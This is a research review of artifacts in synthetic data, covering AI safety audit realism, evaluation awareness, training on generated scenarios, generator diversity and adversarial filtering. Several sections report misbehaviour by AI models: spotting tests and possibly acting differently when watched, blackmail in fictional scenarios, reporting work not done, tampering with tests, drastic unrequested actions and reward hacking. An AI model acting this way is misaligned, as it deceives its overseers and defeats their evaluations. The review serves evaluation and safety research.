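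The researchers looked for an explanation in the judge's reasoning. With the new generator, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7 per cent of cases, down from 21. It still often cited the harmful subject and a story that developed too neatly. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it also tended to cite harm, but rarely a neat story. The neat story therefore looks like an artifact of how the auditor plans a conversation, which better wording can't fix. A judge's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but they are consistent with the failure of the better prompts.

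### Weaknesses of the realism win rate

The order of the two transcripts affects the judge's verdict. In a test with audits about shutdown and scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own goals), Sonnet 4.5 picked the generated transcript 30 to 43 percentage points more often when that transcript came second. For Opus 4.5, a more capable model, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

Showing every pair in both orders balances this bias but still leaves the win rate too high. Suppose the judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in a share $q$ of pairs, and otherwise picks the generated one at a rate $w$. The difference between the two orders is then $q$, and the average win rate is

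$$\frac{q}{2} + (1-q)\,w$$

Even if $w$ were zero, a difference of 30 to 43 points would give a win rate of 15 to 21.5 per cent. The balanced win rates were 28 to 45 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 4.4 to 7 per cent for Opus 4.5. On this simple model, position bias could account for about half of Sonnet 4.5's win rate and most of Opus 4.5's.

The same judges were far better at telling real transcripts from generated ones when they rated them one at a time. Every generated transcript received a lower average score than every real one, which implies a win rate of zero. It is unclear which result is more relevant to safety. A model in the middle of a task has no second transcript for comparison, which suggests that single ratings are more relevant. But Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests when it rated transcripts one at a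 time.

Win rates also depend on the judge's ability. In a small trial of 50 comparisons, Opus 4.5 never picked an audit made with the library of real material, even when that audit came second. Those audits concerned shutdown and scheming, which are harder to disguise than a bug fix, but the 32.8 per cent win rate with Sonnet 4.5 as judge still may not hold with a stronger model.

The choice of real transcripts also affects the result, because most real programming sessions are low-stakes and a judge can do well by assuming that the more dangerous situation is the test. Kissane and colleagues checked for this by pairing real transcripts with each other. Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests, although all of them were real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A judge may therefore mistake a simulated dangerous scenario for the real one well under 50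 per cent of the time, however well the auditor simulates it.

These problems distort the absolute win rate more than they distort a comparison between two kinds of audit under the same judge. The library of real material also improved the ratings of audits judged individually and made the target less likely to mention that it was in a test, so the evidence of an improvement is fairly strong for those coding scenarios.

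### Noticing a test unprompted

A model told to look for a test may find cues that it would overlook while fixing a bug. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompted detection as probably close to an upper limit on evaluation awareness. Unprompted remarks that a situation looks like a test give a lower limit, because a model may notice without writing it down. Researchers also can't always read a model's reasoning, because transcripts from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes include none in readable form, although those from Sonnet 4.6 always include some.

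Unprompted remarks are common enough to show that some models notice. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which certain models voiced suspicion 17 to 21 per cent of the time. The rate in real use seems low but not zero. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, about 1 per cent of responses mentioned a possible test.

How often a model mentions being tested can be a poor guide to how well it can detect tests. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Haiku 4.5 wrongly ranked ordinary audits above real transcripts 66 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 made this mistake in only 3 per cent of pairs. Yet Haiku 4.5 scored higher for voiced awareness, with 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for Opus 4.7. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned tests but identified the audit 99 per cent of the time.

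Petri 2.0 tried to reduce voiced awareness in two ways. A realism classifier, a language model told what counts as plausible, checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if necessary. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding background so that the auditor had less to invent. For Claude models, the median relative drop in voiced awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the revised instructions and 47.3% with both. If the two worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51%, so they seem to remove largely different cues. Anthropic expected unvoiced awareness to fall as well, but had no firm evidence that it did.

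Ahlqvist and colleagues used more computing time on each of the auditor's actions. The auditor drafts four candidates, and a copy of the target criticises each one for anything that would give away the test. The auditor then revises each candidate, and the copy picks the more realistic of the two versions. After two rounds of this, the four remaining candidates are compared in pairs until one is left, which the auditor uses. In the table, each target judges the realism of its own audits, and "concerning behaviour" is a general score for misbehaviour.

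| Target | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, refined audits | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Voiced awareness fell for all four models, although GPT-5.5 had shown little to begin with. A copy of the target helped choose the wording and the target then judged the result, so part of the gain could come from wording that this particular judge rates highly. Early trials with other judges also showed improvements. A more definite drawback was that the auditor strayed from its seed instruction, especially with GPT-5.5, though realism also improved in the audits that stayed close to the instruction.

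For coding tests, they also ran the target inside the software that real coding agents use, such as Claude Code, instead of having the auditor imitate it. This raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Adding the critiques raised GPT-5.5's win rate further, to 9 per cent.

To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, Ahlqvist and colleagues started each audit with the first message from one of 50 real sessions, then compared the audit with that session. No single method raised the win rate to 20 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The tasks were real, so a dangerous or contrived premise can't explain why the models still recognised the audits.

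### Whether behaviour changes

If models behave well because they recognise when they are being tested, more realistic audits should uncover more misbehaviour. The evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 tampered with tests it was supposed to leave alone when audits were more realistic. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, did so slightly more often in realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. The system cards (safety reports) that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 associate lower evaluation awareness with more misaligned behaviour. However, Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to near zero.

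These results are hard to interpret partly because making an audit more realistic also changes the situation. In Anthropic's tests of Petri 2.0, several targets took fewer unrequested drastic actions, probably because the opportunity to misbehave now came later, among routine material, and some models missed it.

Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the changes in their own audits to similar causes. Refined audits were less overt, more gradual and longer for every model they tested. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests that came up within routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported work it had not done, and long tasks give more opportunities for this. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 misbehaved mostly by taking drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found wrongdoing and been bluntly ordered to stand down. Refined audits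 didn't create that situation, so its score fell. None of these explanations depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested.

Small changes in behaviour don't rule out a large effect either. At a win rate of 32.8 per cent, the judge still identified about two audits in three. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might act differently only when almost certain whether a situation is real, and no audit has come close to making a capable model certain of that.

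Recognising tests doesn't seem to be the main reason misbehaviour stays hidden in current models. Ahlqvist and colleagues used about as much computing as the refined audits took to give the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, so it could go back and try other approaches. The worst of these attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the refined audits, even though the target could more easily identify them as tests. They conclude that extra attempts are better for finding misbehaviour in today's models, which rarely appear to game evaluations, and that realism matters more if later models start to game them.

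### What safety training on generated scenarios teaches

Audits show how a finished model behaves, but not whether training on generated scenarios made its behaviour depend on cues. The closest evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios where they acted as autonomous agents. Nearly all of those models' training against harmful behaviour had been chat without tools, and the paper concluded that this gap was largely responsible. In unfamiliar situations that involved tools, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

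*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap. Prompts that models refused in text-only chat led to substantially more violations once tools were available. In some cases, a model wrote a refusal but made the prohibited tool call anyway. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Behaviour in these cases depended on the scenario's format and on a name, which are superficial features but not signs that a model generated the scenario.

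Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on generated scenarios similar to the test, using about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted a temptation to act unethically. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 to 15 per cent. When the responses also reasoned about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1 per cent. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits that were less like the training scenarios.

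A very different dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, did better. With just 3 million tokens, it matched the best result on the original tests and improved the model's overall score in the held-out audits. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises also helped a little, even though the tools weren't useful for the requests.

Training on near-copies of the test improved the model's score without the general improvement that the test was meant to measure. This doesn't show that the model learned to behave well when a scenario looks generated, because the held-out audits were generated too. The results fit just as well with the model having learned a narrower rule, to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test. Researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in real and generated versions of the same situation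 to tell which rule it learned.

### The dispute over synthetic documents about good AI

Some developers also use synthetic data earlier in training, as documents that describe AI systems behaving well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of such text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent, and later training weakened the effect but did not remove it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reduced misbehaviour in agents by adding a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which models learn from documents that discuss the rules they should follow. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude with stories about admirable AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In their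 experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that alignment pretraining may stop working, or do harm, as models get better at recognising how their training data was made. The post acknowledges that this argument is speculative. Its premise is that synthetic documents are easy to spot, partly because nothing else in the training data refers to them. It also cites earlier experiments as evidence that models can learn to give less weight to unreliable sources. The post suggests that a capable model might therefore conclude that its creators had fabricated its picture of the world, and might adopt the role, familiar from fiction, of a child who discovers that its parents lied and turns against them.

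This combines two claims, that models will discount the documents and that they will come to distrust their developers. Only the first has been tested much. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents for each of 24 false claims, for example that cakes bake at 450°F, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Replacing the fictional people and institutions in the documents with well-known ones, or removing them, hardly changed the model's belief in the claims. The original model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs. Even explicitly labelling documents as false made little difference, except for the most implausible claims.

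A reply to the post cites these results as evidence that the source of a document matters little, at least for now. The post's author answers that the same study found that beliefs contradicting basic knowledge were fragile and had distinct internal representations. Beliefs from synthetic documents about AI might be similarly fragile and distinct in a larger model with a more detailed picture of the world. The author also notes that alignment pretraining used far more data, about 11 billion synthetic tokens compared with about 20 million per claim in the study by Slocum and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues accept that greater awareness in future models could weaken the method.

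There is no direct evidence for or against the claim about distrust. One reply is that a model would have to recognise the documents during pretraining or remember them in detail much later, and even then would have no obvious reason to single them out from all the other synthetic data in its training. Another is that a model without this preparation would be more likely to resent its later safety training. The author responds that people use most other synthetic data to teach skills, whereas these documents make claims about the world, and a model may care more about whether those claims are true.

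Both sides support telling models that the documents are synthetic and what they are for. The results on false claims suggest that labelling the documents this way would not make them useless, but the wording of the label could matter. In chat-format training, when Slocum and colleagues instructed the model to pretend that a claim was true, the training no longer changed what it believed.

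## Does generating the data in several ways remove the shortcut?

A cue that varies independently of the label can't help a model predict the label. In the "Actually" example, the first word is useful only because honest answers open with "Actually" far more often than flattering ones do. If half of each kind opened that way, the first-word rule would be right in 50 per cent of pairs, and training would not push the policy towards it. The developer would only have to break the connection between the openings and the label, without removing the word or making the openings realistic.

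Generating the data in several ways is meant to remove the shortcut without listing the cues first. If the generators produce different cues, a cue that marks the right answer in one part of the data may mark the wrong one in another. How far the cues cancel depends on how the developer combines the generators and how much they have in common.

### The origin in robotics

The idea is older than language models. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image, using only simulated images. Simulated images look different from real ones, and a network can come to depend on the simulator's colours or lighting. Tobin and colleagues therefore randomised the simulator rather than trying to make it realistic. Each training image had new lights, a slightly different camera position,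 up to ten irrelevant objects, and random colours, gradients or checker patterns on everything from the table to the robot. The network couldn't use colour to tell objects apart, so it had to use size and shape. They expected that, with enough variation in training, the network would treat the real world as one more variation.

The networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average in 480 webcam photographs. They were still more accurate on simulated images, where the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm. Tobin and colleagues kept the table at one height. Nothing in training discouraged the networks from relying on that height, so they would probably have done worse with a table of a different height.

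*Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces this approach, called domain randomisation, to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi. He suggested completely randomising all aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. This requires knowing which aspects are which and controlling each one separately. Developers can do that in a simulator with a setting for each light and texture, but a language model has no setting for how often it writes "Actually". Developers of text data can only vary the prompt, the model or the procedure and hope that such habits vary too.

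### How a pool of generators can cancel a cue

For preference pairs from two fixed generators, the accuracy of a rule that uses a single feature depends on the gap between the two generators' rates for that feature. Curci and colleagues extend this result to a pool. Suppose that example $i$ has its own chosen generator $c_i$ and rejected generator $r_i$, and that generator $g$ shows the feature at a rate $p(g)$. The same rule as before, which picks the response with the feature, is right on example $i$ with probability

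$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(c_i) - p(r_i)\big]$$

With two fixed generators, the bracket is the same for every example. With a pool, it changes from one example to the next and can be negative. The rule's accuracy on the whole dataset is the average of this expression. The best fixed rule, which may be the opposite one, therefore has

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big|\,\text{mean}_i\big[p(c_i) - p(r_i)\big]\Big|$$

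The averaging comes before the absolute value, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. In the invented example below, each of three pairs of generators writes a third of the data, and the feature is a bulleted list.

| Generator pair | Lists in chosen responses | Lists in rejected responses | Gap | "Pick the list" | Best rule for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | +0.7 | 85% | 85% |
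| B | 30% | 80% | −0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| C | 40% | 60% | −0.2 | 40% | 60% |
| All three | 53% | 53% | 0 | 50% | 73% |

Data from pair A alone would strongly reward lists. In the pooled data, the examples from B and C favor responses without lists, so always preferring lists is no better than guessing.

Generating the data in several ways only works if the generators vary within each kind of prompt. If pair A wrote all the mathematics, B all the coding and C everything else, a policy could learn a separate rule for each subject and be right 73 per cent of the time. A developer who assigns each subject to the model that is best at it creates this problem.

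The cue must also be unrelated to quality across the pool. If stronger models generally write more lists, the gaps might be +0.7, +0.3 and +0.2, which average 0.4, and picking the list is then right 70 per cent of the time. Curci and colleagues acknowledge this case and attribute the correlation to the available models rather than the sampling. Adding more generators of the same kind would not obviously reduce the correlation.

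The formula is also limited to one feature at a time. Suppose the two models in each pair come from the same family and share a recognisable trait, such as a typical opening. A policy could use the trait to work out which pair wrote a response and then apply that pair's rule for lists, which again gives 73 per cent even if all three pairs write about every subject. The policy should learn this rule more slowly than "prefer lists" because it is more complicated, but Sun and colleagues' classifiers show that responses usually contain the information it needs.

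### Nine generators without a judge

Curci and colleagues tested whether a larger pool of models helps without a judge to compare the responses. They could no longer label the larger model's response as chosen, because size is a poor guide to quality across model families. For instance, Gemma2-2B beats Qwen1.5-4B on their benchmarks with about half the parameters. So they sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on instruction following, school maths and coding. For each prompt, they picked two tiers at random, drew one model from each, and labelled the higher tier's response as chosen.

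They had earlier tried a pool of seven models, all from the single-pair experiments. Three large models wrote the chosen responses, and four smaller ones wrote the rejected responses. The table gives the change in average benchmark score, in percentage points.

| Trained model | Single pairs, average | Seven generators | Nine generators | Judged data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
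| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using nine generators worked better than the average single pair for three of the four models, but each gained at most about half as much as it did from judged data. The fourth, Mistral, gained almost nothing. It also gained little from judged data, and it was one of the nine generators, though nobody has tested whether its being a generator mattered.

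Most of the improvement came from one benchmark, IFEval, which measures instruction following. Qwen1.5-4B's change in IFEval score went from −0.05 points with single pairs to +9.11 with nine generators, while its average change on the other six benchmarks fell from +0.18 to −0.89. The average change on those six rose for Gemma2-2B (from +0.51 to +0.90) and Qwen2-1.5B (from +0.26 to +0.63).

Curci and colleagues favour weaker shortcuts as the explanation for these gains, but the gains could also come from a clearer difference in quality within the new pool. Its top-tier models scored between 71 and 77 per cent on a strict version of IFEval, and its bottom tier between 16 and 47, whereas one of the single pairs consisted of two Gemma 2 models that scored 77 and 73. Policies trained on the pool may have improved because they saw better examples of instruction following. The seven-generator pool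 allows a somewhat cleaner comparison because it reuses the earlier models, and it improved on single pairs by at most 0.39 points.

The design also left a perfect shortcut in place. Because the higher tier's response was always the chosen one, a policy that recognised all nine models and learned their tiers could predict every label without judging any answer. It would have to learn nine writing styles instead of the two in a single pair, so pooling made the authorship rule harder to learn but no less accurate. Single cues probably still predicted the label to some extent too. Models in the middle tier were chosen as often as they were rejected, so their habits cancel out, but the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on any cue is still about two-thirds of the difference between the top and bottom tiers. If the top tier used lists in 70 per cent of responses and the bottom tier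 in 40, lists alone would predict the label 60 per cent of the time. A judge weakens both shortcuts because it sometimes prefers the weaker model's answer, which may partly explain why the judged data did better.

Curci and colleagues do not report how well style predicts the label in the pooled data. The benchmark scores can't show whether the style cues became weaker, but running their style classifier on the pooled data would.

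### Ways to vary the data

Studies of ways to vary synthetic data other than using more models mostly measure how varied the data is or how useful it is for training. Few test whether a particular shortcut disappears.

**Sampling settings** are the easiest thing to change and seem to achieve the least. Sun and colleagues found that a classifier could barely distinguish responses generated at different temperatures. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. At a temperature of 1.0, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. With a sampling method designed for diversity and a temperature of 2.0, 61.2 per cent of response pairs still had a similarity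 above 0.8.

**Prompts** have more effect. In *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), asking for twenty examples per request, rather than one, reduced repetitive phrasing by 25 to 28 per cent. Classifiers trained on the resulting data scored better on nearly every measure, with gains of 6 to 43.8 points in F1 (a combination of precision and recall). A model can avoid repeating its previous examples if it can see them, and Proebsting and Poliak's generators could not see theirs.

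A developer can also specify attributes of the data, such as the topic or the speaker's style. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) did this for dialogues that train a classifier to recognise what a user wants. Varying the style helped both classifiers tested, while varying the topic helped only one, and only slightly. The paper explains that style diversity stops the classifier from associating a style with a class, which is the principle behind domain randomisation, but it presents this explanation as a belief. Accuracy could also have improved because the varied dialogues were closer to real ones.

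**Rewording** finished text helped less in the same study than asking for different styles from the start, though it still made data generated without any attributes 4.7 per cent more useful. Rewording doesn't reliably hide where a text came from, since Sun and colleagues could still identify the original model more than 90 per cent of the time. The choice of rewording model may matter little for general ability. *BeyondWeb* (2025) compared four models from different families that rephrased source text for pretraining, and the models trained on the results scored between 48.9 and 49.9 per cent. But each dataset was reworded by only one model, so the comparison didn't test mixing rewording models, and an average score can hide a shortcut.

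*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of two sizes on data from either one or **several source models**. Those trained on data from several models predicted human-written text better and kept a wider vocabulary than those trained on data from one. The smaller Llama even predicted human text better than it had before fine-tuning. This is good evidence that mixing sources keeps a model from narrowing towards one generator's style. It doesn't show whether mixing also stops a model from using style to predict a label, because the models were fine-tuned on plain responses with no labels to predict.

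**Real seed data** varies the content. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) built synthetic maths datasets by having GPT-4.1 write new problems based on real ones. With fewer real problems as seeds, GPT-4.1 wrote more variations on each. The test performance of a small Llama model fine-tuned on each dataset correlated with the dataset's measured diversity. The same two models wrote the problems and solutions for every dataset, so their habits would have been present regardless of the number of seeds.

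### Rules instead of a language model

A more drastic change is to generate the data without a language model. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to invent a world of 1,000 people with families, friends, jobs and hobbies. Templates turned each person into a short encyclopedia article, and a grammar produced about 55,000 questions such as "Who is the friend of the parent of Alice?", some with up to seven steps. A logic program computed the answers, so the answer key couldn't contain a language model's mistakes. Kabra and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train four small models to answer these questions by searching the articles.

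All four models improved on all six benchmarks of real search questions, even though they could have learned only the templates, which are far more repetitive than any language model's output. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B's score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 40.1 to 60.9. Memorising the invented facts could not have helped, because they had nothing to do with the real world. The agents also did about as well in a newly generated world of the same size, which suggests that they had learned to search.

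With the same number of training questions, real questions gave Qwen2.5-3B a higher average than invented worlds (56.7 against 52.2) on three benchmarks that drew on the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia as the real training questions. Invented worlds gave better results on two of three newer benchmarks. Kabra and colleagues trace this to a shortcut in the real data, where an agent can skip the search if it already remembers the fact. They tested the model on two versions of the same questions, one about real entities and one about fictional ones. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 8 points higher on the real version. Training on real questions widened the gap to 11 points, and training on invented worlds removed it. However, invented worlds had the advantage on newer benchmarks only for the two Qwen models. For Llama and Phi, real questions still led, but by a smaller margin.

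Data generated by rules also has artifacts. When Kabra and colleagues added conditions to the questions, as in "the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice", agents learned to paste the whole question into a single search. The rare attribute brought up the right article immediately, so the agents never learned to break a question into steps, and they did worse on real questions. The researchers also dropped "how many" questions because they were easy to reward-hack. They corrected the original question sampler, which started each chain from a person and walked forwards, because people with few connections turned up too often as answers. Such faults are easier to correct in rules than in a language model, because someone can find the line of code responsible.

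### What all the generators share

If every generator produces the same artifact, pooling their data won't remove it. Jiang and colleagues found that responses from different models to the same prompt had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may therefore not give true diversity. They suggest shared data or contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but could not check either.

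Researchers dispute the size of this effect. Randomly paired responses had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but those responses mostly answered different prompts, and any two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a motto. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, though some remains after allowing for this. They also dispute the best-known example, in which models' metaphors about time supposedly fell into two clusters, and show that changing the prompt reliably raises measured diversity. They leave open whether the effect as a whole is real. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues accept that random pairs are not a matched baseline.

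The effect of similarity between models depends on the kind of artifact. Suppose every generator in a pool of preference data uses the same stock phrase equally often. The gap is then zero for every pair, so the phrase can't predict which response is chosen. But it still marks the text as generated, even after pooling. Wu and Khatua's log-probabilities are consistent with this, since one model assigned another's replies about the same probability as its own, and real replies a much lower one. A safety test with scenarios from five models may therefore look as artificial as one with scenarios from a single model.

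However, pooling also fails to remove shared habits that are linked to a label. When one model writes the examples for every label, it can develop a habit that is more common under one of them, as "swimming" was in contradictions. If other models have the same habit, the differences between labels run in the same direction and don't cancel when the data is pooled. Proebsting and Poliak's classifiers carried over well from one generator's inference data to another's, so at least some of the giveaway words were linked to the same labels across generators.

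### Adding real data

Mixing in real examples to break a cue that all generators share can create a new shortcut. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) studied image datasets in which the background predicts the class in most images. For example, most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. Earlier work had balanced such datasets by adding generated images of the rare combinations.

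In an invented dataset of 100 real landbirds and 100 real waterbirds, 95 of the landbirds are on land and 95 of the waterbirds are on water, so the background predicts the class 95 per cent of the time. Adding 90 generated landbirds on water and 90 generated waterbirds on land makes all four combinations equally common, and the background alone no longer predicts the class. But a classifier that can tell generated images from real ones can still match birds to their usual background in real images and do the opposite in generated ones. This gives the right answer for 190 of the 200 real images and all 180 generated ones, or 97.4 per cent, which is slightly better than the background alone did on the original dataset.

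Qraitem and colleagues prove that no choice of added images removes the shortcut entirely, because the real images stay the same and the background still predicts the class among them. This result matters only if the classifier can tell real images from generated ones, but image generators leave traces that make this possible.

Their remedy is to train the classifier first on generated images alone in which every combination of class and background is equally common, and then fine-tune it on the biased real images. The table gives accuracy on the combination where the classifier does worst, for real images of birds and dogs, averaged over several strengths of bias.

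| Training data | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Balanced generated images only | 51.2% |
| Real images mixed with a balanced generated set | 48.9% |
| Real images mixed with generated images of the rare combinations | 59.5% |
| Real images first, then balanced generated ones | 59.6% |
| Balanced generated images first, then real ones | 72.6% |

Mixing the sources still worked much better than using real images only, so the new shortcut did not cancel the benefit of balancing. The procedure in the fifth row also keeps the two sources apart but does no better than the best mixture, which suggests that separation is only part of the explanation and that finishing on real data matters as much. Balance in the first stage matters too. On photographs of faces, worst-group accuracy was 82.3 per cent with a balanced first stage, 69.6 per cent when the generated images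 had the same bias as the real ones, and 58.9 per cent without generated images.

The evidence that classifiers trained on the mixtures learned to recognise the source is indirect. Inside those classifiers, real and generated images formed separate clusters, and maps of which pixels mattered sometimes highlighted generation errors, such as a dog's missing toe. Fine-tuning on biased images in the second stage can also teach the bias again. Adding a standard correction for imbalanced groups at that stage raised worst-group accuracy by about 3 points.

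Noriega Cedeño (2026), in *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, tried to remove the source cue before adding generated brain scans to 4,896 real ones. The study passed both kinds through the same masking, cropping and brightness correction. The background had to be blanked before resizing, because the reverse order would have left an edge that revealed the source. GPT-5.5 then told real scans from generated ones 57.7 per cent of the time, where chance is 50, among the 899 of 2,016 scans for which it had correctly named both the diagnosis and the viewing angle. A classifier trained to distinguish them might do much better.

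The effect on diagnosis depended on the classifier. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, gained nothing from the generated scans. A small neural network improved from 93.9 to about 95 per cent, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A larger pretrained network gained 1.02 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.54.

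Noriega Cedeño trained twelve separate generators, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing angle, which may have introduced an artifact that the shared processing could not remove. Any trace peculiar to one generator predicts the diagnosis perfectly among the generated scans and is absent from the real ones. A classifier that learned such traces would do well in training without getting better at classifying real scans, which could be one reason the gains were small. Using a single generator for all the diagnoses, or several for each and checking that their traces don't line up with the label, would test this.

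## How can several discriminators be used together against artifacts?

Varying the generators doesn't remove the cues they all share, and a developer may not know what those cues are. A discriminator can find some of them without being told what to look for, but like other trained classifiers it tends to rely on the easiest cue and overlook the rest. Using several discriminators helps if each catches some of what the others miss. Suppose each of five discriminators misses 40 per cent of the artifacts in a dataset. If their misses are unrelated, about 1 per cent of the artifacts go undetected by all five. If they all miss the same artifacts, 40 per cent go undetected, the same as with one discriminator.

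A developer can use discriminators to filter the data before training, to change the loss so that the model gains less from learning a shortcut, or to lower the reward for outputs that show artifacts.

### Filtering the data with AFLite

The best-known filter is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which removes examples whose labels are too easy for simple classifiers to predict. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for common-sense problems written by crowd workers. A typical problem asks whether Robert, who woke at nine, or Samuel, who woke at six, had less time to get ready for school. They had about 53,000 valid problems and filtered them as follows:

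1. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems, set those aside, and used it to turn each of the other 47,000 into an embedding.
2. They trained 64 linear classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding, each on a different random sample of 10,000 problems.
3. Each classifier predicted the answers to the problems outside its own sample. A problem's score is the share of these predictions that were right.
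4. They removed the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 scored at least 0.75.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 on the remaining problems until a round removed fewer than 500.

A classifier's predictions count only on problems it wasn't trained on, because it can memorise its training examples and get them right without using a cue. In the first round, each problem is left out of the training samples of about 50 classifiers, and it becomes a candidate for removal if at least 38 of them get it right.

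AFLite's filtering left 12,282 problems. One cue it found was emotional tone. In a sentence about a monkey that loved some balls and ignored some blocks, the word "exciting" describes the balls, and a classifier can match "exciting" with "loved" without understanding the sentence. A filter based on single words hardly reduced the separation between the two answers in the embeddings (from 2.53 to 2.42, measured as KL divergence), while AFLite reduced it to 0.12. AFLite had an advantage on this measure because it filtered on the same embeddings.

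Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested AFLite more widely in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*. The table shows accuracy on the SNLI inference dataset. The random subset shows how much of the drop comes from having less training data.

| | Full data (550,000 examples) | Random subset (92,000) | Filtered data (92,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
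| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

For comparison, a simpler filter used a single model to remove the most predictable examples in one pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1 per cent on the remaining examples, higher than after the full procedure, so the full procedure removed more of what RoBERTa was using. But the full procedure both used many classifiers and repeated the process, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference.

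Lower scores on filtered data show that the task became harder, but not that models trained on it learn a better rule. To test whether they do, Le Bras and colleagues used the HANS cases where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. On the three kinds of case in HANS, a model trained on 182,000 filtered examples scored 94.1, 46.3 and 38.5 per cent, compared with 88.4, 28.2 and 21.7 per cent for a model trained on all 550,000 examples. The improvement is substantial, but a model that simply answered "entailment" less often would also score higher on these cases. On other test sets the differences were small, and neither model was consistently better.

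### What a filter throws away

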